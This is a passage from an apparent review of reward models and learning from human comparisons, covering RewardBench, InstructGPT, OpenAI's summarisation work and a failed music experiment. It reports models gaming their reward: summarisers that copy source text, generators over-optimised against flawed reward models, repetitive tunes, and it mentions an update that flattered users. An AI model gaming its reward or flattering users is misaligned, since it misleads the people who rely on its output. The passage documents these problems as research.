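The researchers had models write many versions of a Python function and pick the one with the highest score. Even with a better ranking, choosing from more versions sometimes lowered the chance that the pick was correct, which is a small-scale example of over-optimisation.

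Askell and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed for a new task. Between pretraining and the final training, they added a stage on millions of pairs drawn from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as suspected vandalism. With only 500 pairs for the final task, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters. Smaller models did not appear to benefit, so BERT-scale networks may still need comparisons made for the specific task.

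The stage worked better when the researchers trained the model on labeled answers instead of training it to score the better answer above the worse one. If answer A ranked above answer B, the model learned to prefer A with a "good" label to A with a "bad" label, and B with a "bad" label to B with a "good" label. With 500 pairs for the final task, this change raised accuracy by about five points on average. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned one website's ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another.

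### Small encoders as reward models in 2025

By 2025 most developers built reward models from large generative language models. In *Tiny Reward Models*, published that July, Sarah Pan tested whether the newer encoder ModernBERT could serve as a reward model with 150 or 400 million parameters.

Pan got better results by training the encoder to fill in a blank, as it had in pretraining, than by the more obvious method of adding a layer that turns its output into a score. She gave the encoder an instruction, the two candidate replies labelled 0 and 1, and finally the words "The better option is choice" followed by a blank. Training then raised the probability of the right label in the blank.

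She trained a separate specialist for each of three subjects and froze some lower layers to preserve what they had learned. The reasoning specialists also used DoRA, a method that adds small, structured corrections to the pretrained weights instead of changing them all freely. The table shows each specialist's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. Reasoning covers maths and code, and safety covers when to refuse a request.

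| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| ModernBERT-base, three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| ModernBERT-large, one model for all subjects | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, an earlier encoder | 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
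| Llama3-SteerLM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The large reasoning specialist matched a reward model 175 times its size, and the safety specialist came within four points of it. The chat specialist was 11 points behind, and even the earlier encoder scored higher on chat. Pan suggests that large generators benefit from previous training on conversations. When she trained the encoder for one pass over conversational data before the comparisons, its chat score rose to 83.9%. She also blames a shortage of good public comparisons of conversations. The number of pairs alone can't explain the result, because the chat specialist had about 180,000, over three times as many as the reasoning specialist.

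The single model for all subjects did worse than even the small specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either. A developer who uses the specialists therefore has to know the subject of each request to choose a specialist.

The comparison with the larger models is also uneven because the specialists process both replies together, whereas RewardBench normally has a reward model score each reply separately. Processing both together probably makes the difference between them easier to detect. It also means the specialists don't give each reply its own score, which reinforcement learning usually needs. To choose the best of 16 replies, a developer would have to run at least 15 comparisons, and the specialists' choices could form a cycle.

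Pan takes the success of DoRA and frozen layers as a sign that training drew out abilities the encoder already had. That would fit the results with a frozen BERT, but she didn't test the parts of the recipe separately or report how ModernBERT ranked the replies before training. The best settings also varied a lot, with 26 frozen layers for the large chat specialist and two for the small one.

### Why RewardBench 2 makes older scores look generous

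*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 requests in six subjects. In most subjects, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

Going from two replies to four lowers scores even if the replies are no harder to judge. Suppose a reward model ranks a good reply above any single bad one with probability *p*. If its mistakes were independent, it would rank the good reply above three bad ones with probability *p*³, so 90% would become 73%. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because a good reply that is ranked above one bad reply is more likely to be ranked above the others.

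This calculation comes close to some of the results. One of Malik and colleagues' own reward models scored 88.9% on the original test and 72.6% on the new one, and cubing 88.9% gives 70%. Much of the fall may therefore come from the format, although the two tests also cover different subjects.

The older scores are also suspect because the original test took its requests from existing evaluations, which developers may have used while building their models. About 70% of the requests in the new test are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Scores on the two tests also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which they take as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the original test.

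Reward models are also weak on some of the new subjects. The best one in the comparison, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 84.1%. It scored above 96% on safety and on telling relevant replies from irrelevant ones, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter "u". Most of the other leading models scored below 55% on those instructions.

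Pan tested her specialists only on the original RewardBench. Cubing their scores gives a rough guess at how they would do with four replies. Their average would fall from 86.4% to 64%, and their chat score from 78.8% to 49%, which shows that the same ability can score much lower in a different format.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from different starting networks on the same mixture of comparisons. This separates the effect of the starting network from the effect of the comparisons better than the news-summary experiment did. The table shows the best average score for each starting network.

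| Starting network | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 64.9% | 72.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 68.2% | 73.3% |

The networks were trained on the same comparisons, so their scores differ mainly because of what each had learned beforehand. On maths, the reward model built from the tuned Qwen scored 71.6%, while one built from a Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 69.9%. These networks were far larger than BERT, but the pattern matches RoBERTa's lead over BERT on the ETHICS task.

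Reward models with higher average scores on RewardBench 2 also tended to pick better replies in best-of-*n* selection. Across 113 models, the correlation between the score and the quality of the replies picked from sets of 16 was 0.87. The scores were a less reliable guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter generator that began with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with a reward model built from the same generator raised the average to 60.2, even though that reward model scored only 49.8% on RewardBench 2. A reward model built from a different version of Llama scored 72.6%, but training with it raised the average only to 54.5.

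They attribute the failure to the mismatch between the reward model's starting network and the generator. If they are right, this is a concern for BERT because it can never share a starting network with the generator it trains. The mismatch doesn't always cause failure, since Böhm and colleagues improved a summariser with a BERT reward, but their summariser only had to choose sentences from an article.

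## Whether larger models or more examples can replace comparisons

A developer who wants a generator to write better replies could spend the same money on comparisons, on a larger model, which might have learned more about what people like, or on more examples of good replies for ordinary fine-tuning. If pretraining already supplies most of the preferences, a larger model or more examples should work about as well as comparisons. Supporters of comparisons predict that a small model trained on people's choices will beat a much larger one trained without them. OpenAI ran the best-known tests between 2019 and 2022, first on stories and summaries and then on its customers' requests.

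### Five thousand choices about style

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, near the top of the BERT-scale range, for their story tasks. They first fine-tuned it on books so that it would write fiction. Raters read a short excerpt and four continuations of up to 24 tokens, and picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

Training on 5,000 human choices changed the writing a lot. On 1,024 new excerpts, a majority of three raters preferred the trained model's continuation to the untuned model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a police station counter. The untuned model had one of them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

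Training on more human choices hardly helped. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices 48% of the time for happiness and 47% for description when it was compared with models trained on 20,000. This fits the elicitation view, since a network that already represents the features of cheerful prose needs little data to be trained to produce it. But the untuned model was a weak opponent because it had no instruction to write cheerfully. The researchers didn't test a larger model or one fine-tuned on examples of cheerful fiction.

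### Summaries that copied the source

Summarising took far more data. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on 60,000 choices among summaries of Reddit posts and another on 60,000 choices among summaries of news articles. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same GPT-2 on the full training sets of human-written summaries, which hold many more than 60,000 examples. They also tried copying the first three sentences of the source, which involves no learning. The table shows how often a majority of three raters preferred the summary from the model trained on choices.

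| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The same, then trained on 60,000 choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows cast doubt on the striking win for comparisons over examples in the second row. They show that a model with fewer than a billion parameters was apparently far better than people at summarising, yet lost to a very simple rule.

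The model had learned to copy. The next table shows the copying rates from OpenAI's post about the project and the results of an accuracy check. For the check, the researchers read 30 summaries of each kind from each model and counted those in which the source supported every statement.

| Source of the summary | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
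|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, then trained on choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | | |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, but the models that paraphrased often introduced errors by swapping names or merging two sentences. After fine-tuning on human-written summaries, GPT-2's output sounded like a person summarising, but most of its Reddit summaries contained something false.

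The tuned model copied the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of articles, but almost never did so when a post began with a greeting such as "hi" or an article began with a label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues don't attribute this selectivity to the human comparisons, because the untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

They also tested whether raters need to see the model's latest writing. In the main runs, they kept collecting choices during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. The resulting model wrote better summaries than one whose raters had seen only the original GPT-2's summaries. It won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of articles according to the paper's results table, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. On the story tasks, collecting choices during training made no difference. The summary result is also uncertain, because the researchers could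 do only a few runs and the results varied a lot between them. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 choices won just 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000.

### Why the raters liked copies

One explanation is that the raters followed their instructions. The instructions said that a summary is bad if it includes information that isn't in the text, and they didn't mention copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the copying.

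This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. The other explanation is that many raters wanted to work fast, so they checked whether a summary repeated the source, which is quicker than judging how well it conveys the point. OpenAI reported that its researchers disagreed with the raters and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Collecting choices during training made the problem hard to catch, because raters had to return each choice about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text, which left little time for quality control.

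The agreement figures give the shortcut some support. On Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same text out of four 46% of the time, but a rater and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. Raters who share a rule that the researchers don't use would produce this pattern, but it could also be due to chance, since the figures for raters and researchers have margins of error of five points. On happy stories, two raters agreed 38% of the time, and a rater and a researcher agreed 44% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers, but its table assigns those figures to pairs of raters.)

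A year later, Stiennon and colleagues studied the same puzzle with raters they supervised closely. These raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers read the 20 of 143 cases where this preference was strongest and decided it was reasonable. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key fact, often because its author assumed readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly with the new raters, whereas the earlier raters had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The shortcut therefore looks like the better explanation for Reddit, though the researchers had also removed many of the weakest human-written summaries from the dataset.

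The sign error that made a story model write sexually explicit text also shows how closely a model can follow its raters' instructions. Raters were told to treat such text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was, so the flipped sign rewarded it. To catch such mistakes sooner, Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater halt a training run, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

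### Raters who worked with the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected comparisons before changing much else. They gathered comparisons in large batches between training runs, which gave them time to check the work. They paid raters by the hour, trained them on examples with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest. Each rater got 10 to 20% of their questions from a common pool, so the researchers could compare answers across raters.

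The task also made it harder for raters to take shortcuts. They compared two summaries at a time instead of four. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better.

On one set of pairs, raters now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73% of the time). These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones, because guessing gives 50% with two texts and 25% with four. Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time.

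### A small model with comparisons against a large one without

Stiennon and colleagues used these comparisons to train generators with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The smaller one is just above BERT scale. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, fine-tuned only on human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

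Part of the lead came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries and raters liked the extra coverage. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the comparison-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The advantage carried over to news articles, which the Reddit models had not trained on. On a scale from 1 to 7, the larger model trained on Reddit comparisons averaged 5.25 for its news summaries. A model of the same size fine-tuned on Reddit summaries averaged 4.41. One fine-tuned on news summaries averaged 5.40, but its summaries were much longer. The model trained on comparisons had apparently learned something about good summaries in general.

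Most of the copying had also disappeared. On Reddit posts, summaries from the models trained on comparisons shared 46 to 53% of their word pairs with the source, close to the 49% for models trained only on examples. Better raters may not be the only reason. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model from the same kind of starting point, it also copied little.

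That starting point matters because the winning models had learned from examples before comparisons. The experiment shows that ten times the parameters couldn't make up for missing comparisons on this task, but it didn't test whether more or better examples could. A fair test would have required paying raters to spend the same thousands of hours writing excellent summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues say they didn't do because of the cost. Their examples were also mediocre, since raters gave full marks to only 23% of the posters' own summaries. LIMA later got good results from 1,000 carefully chosen examples, though with a far larger model.

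### Does a larger model's probability match people's choices?

If larger models represent preferences better, the probabilities they give to texts might match people's choices more closely. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with pairs of summaries from the same generator. The table shows how often each method's choice matched a rater's. The two probability columns use models fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and the last column shows how often a second rater agreed with the first.

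| Generator that wrote both summaries | Log probability, 1.3 billion | Log probability, 6.7 billion | Reward model, 6.7 billion | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, examples only | 58.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7 billion, examples only | 54.5% | 54.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion, trained on comparisons | 48.0% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

A model five times larger agreed with raters three points more often on one set of summaries and no more often on the others. On summaries from the model trained on comparisons, both models' probabilities predicted raters' choices no better than chance. The reward model, which was no larger than the better of the two, agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

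One fault of the probabilities is their bias towards short texts. The shorter summary had the higher probability in about 70% of pairs, while raters slightly favoured the longer one. Averaging per token, as other researchers do, would reduce this bias.

Larger networks help when they learn from comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, moving from the smallest network, about the size of BERT-base, to the largest would add about 11 points, whereas using eight times as many comparisons would add only about three. A developer with a fixed set of comparisons can therefore get higher accuracy by using a larger network. This supports the elicitation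 view only partly, because the larger network still needs some comparisons to learn from.

The reward models also detected a kind of mistake that can add little to a pretraining loss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher about 93% of the time, and the larger one did so about 97% of the time.

### Pushing the score too far

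Those reward models still scored some summaries oddly. Reddit has a forum where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves without asking for advice. When Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of these stories, the smaller reward model gave the altered version a higher score about two-thirds of the time. Many of the posts it trained on did ask for advice, so it had probably learned to associate the question with good summaries.

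Training a generator against a reward model pushes it to exploit errors like this one. The researchers trained a range of generators against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and had raters compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains while raters liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. One generator reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, compared with only 14 to 18 for the models behind the main results.

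They also used best-of-*n* selection, with up to 2,048 samples, to compare the learned score with ROUGE. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner and peaked at a much lower level of human preference. The learned score could therefore also be over-optimised, but less easily than ROUGE. People judged the results in this experiment, whereas the later one used a gold reward model, so this one shows over-optimisation as measured by real human preferences.

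### InstructGPT against a model a hundred times its size

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to a broader range of tasks than summarization, using requests that OpenAI's customers typed into a test page for its models, from story ideas to questions about code. Contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. For about 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Each ranking supplied many comparisons for the reward model, up to 36 when there were nine replies. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 requests with no human labels.

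Raters preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This result, the most quoted in favour of human feedback, overstates what comparisons contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations. The original GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because it had only learned to continue web text. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story assignments instead of the story.

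Results at a single size better separate the effects of prompting, demonstrations and comparisons. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's replies to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with a few examples, so a good prompt closed some of the gap, as supporters of elicitation would expect. Against a GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations, InstructGPT won 73% of the time. This is the best estimate of what training on comparisons added, though the comparisons also required more human work than the demonstrations alone.

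Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks with instructions, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The smaller set of more relevant examples therefore worked better, but the project did not test a million examples of that kind.

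Lower loss on the demonstrations also did not mean that people preferred the model. The loss on demonstrations outside the training set began to rise after one pass through the data, but raters preferred models that had trained for longer, and the researchers settled on 16 passes.

Training on human feedback took much less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on feedback made more sense than training a larger model.

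### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised sensitive or harmful text and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the text they worked on was in English. Usually only one contractor judged each set of replies.

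Ouyang and colleagues say the model was trained to match the stated preferences of a particular group, not human values in general. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases, so their preferences also influenced the model. The preferences of the customers who sent the requests did too. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The raters did not know who had sent a request or why.

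InstructGPT learned more than the habits of the 40 people who supplied its training data. Another group of contractors, who had contributed no training data and taken no screening test, preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the original raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. But the new group came from the same two suppliers, so its preferences are weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

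### What got worse

Training on comparisons lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to bring back the pretraining loss. During reinforcement learning they also trained the model to predict ordinary web text, so that it maximised

average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log (π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

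where ρ is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations and γ sets the weight of the web text. This recovered most of the lost ground without making the replies less popular with raters, although reading comprehension and translation stayed below GPT-3's level. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. A pretraining loss may be a poor measure of what people prefer, but here it protected abilities that the raters' choices didn't cover.

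When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was generally more truthful, but its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters' preference for a small model's replies therefore doesn't guarantee that the replies are true.

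InstructGPT was less harmful than GPT-3 on some measures but not others. It produced about 25% less toxic text when told to be respectful, about the same amount when given no such instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes. During training, raters had prioritized helpfulness, even when a request might do harm, and the model learned to follow all kinds of instructions.

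It also picked up some of the raters' caution. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. The researchers suspect it learned to hedge because they had told raters to reward humility.

### A small attempt that didn't work

These successes came from a company with paid raters and a lot of hardware. The independent writer Gwern Branwen tried the method with fewer resources, using OpenAI's released code, and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. The smallest GPT-2 wrote poems and folk tunes in a text notation, and Branwen compared them in pairs, listening to about ten seconds of each tune. After about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of training between November 2019 and January 2020, the trained model won 93 of 210 pairs in a blind test, or 44% (the page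 gives 46%). With so few pairs, the shortfall from half could be chance, but the result rules out a large improvement.

The reward model gave high scores to tunes that repeated the same few notes, even though repetition was one of the faults the ratings were supposed to remove. Branwen eventually wrote a long list of such patterns by hand so that a program could reject them. The released code also contained a rule, meant for English prose, that gave any text without a full stop a fixed score of −1. Folk tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops, so nearly every tune got the same score and the model could learn nothing until Branwen found the rule.

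*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* attributes its failure to too few ratings, since summaries had needed 60,000. That may be right, but Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 for happy story continuations. Their network was about six times larger than Branwen's, and it only had to add a sentence to existing prose, whereas Branwen's had to compose whole tunes. Branwen also weakened the KL penalty to let the model explore, which would have made a poor reward model easier to exploit. Because the failure has so many possible causes, it is weak evidence against using comparisons at BERT scale. It does suggest that a few thousand comparisons are enough only when the network has already learned most of the task in pretraining.

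### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Contractors provided most of the human guidance for InstructGPT, and they ranked replies to more than twice as many requests as they wrote replies for. Developers now combine comparisons with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes a process with the same basic steps. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on good replies written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of these rewards, so its account doesn't show how much human comparisons still contribute.

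That share probably varies with the task. A developer needs no rater where a program can check the answer, as in much of maths and coding. A language model can judge the quality of ordinary prose, as in the 2026 work by Tan and colleagues that used model judges during pretraining. But some research on open-ended replies still uses comparisons. Malik and colleagues, for example, trained their 2025 reward models on preference pairs.

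A developer who replaces the rater with a model still needs to know whether the model's judgments match people's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade sycophancy in 2026, and they needed human labels to check its grades.
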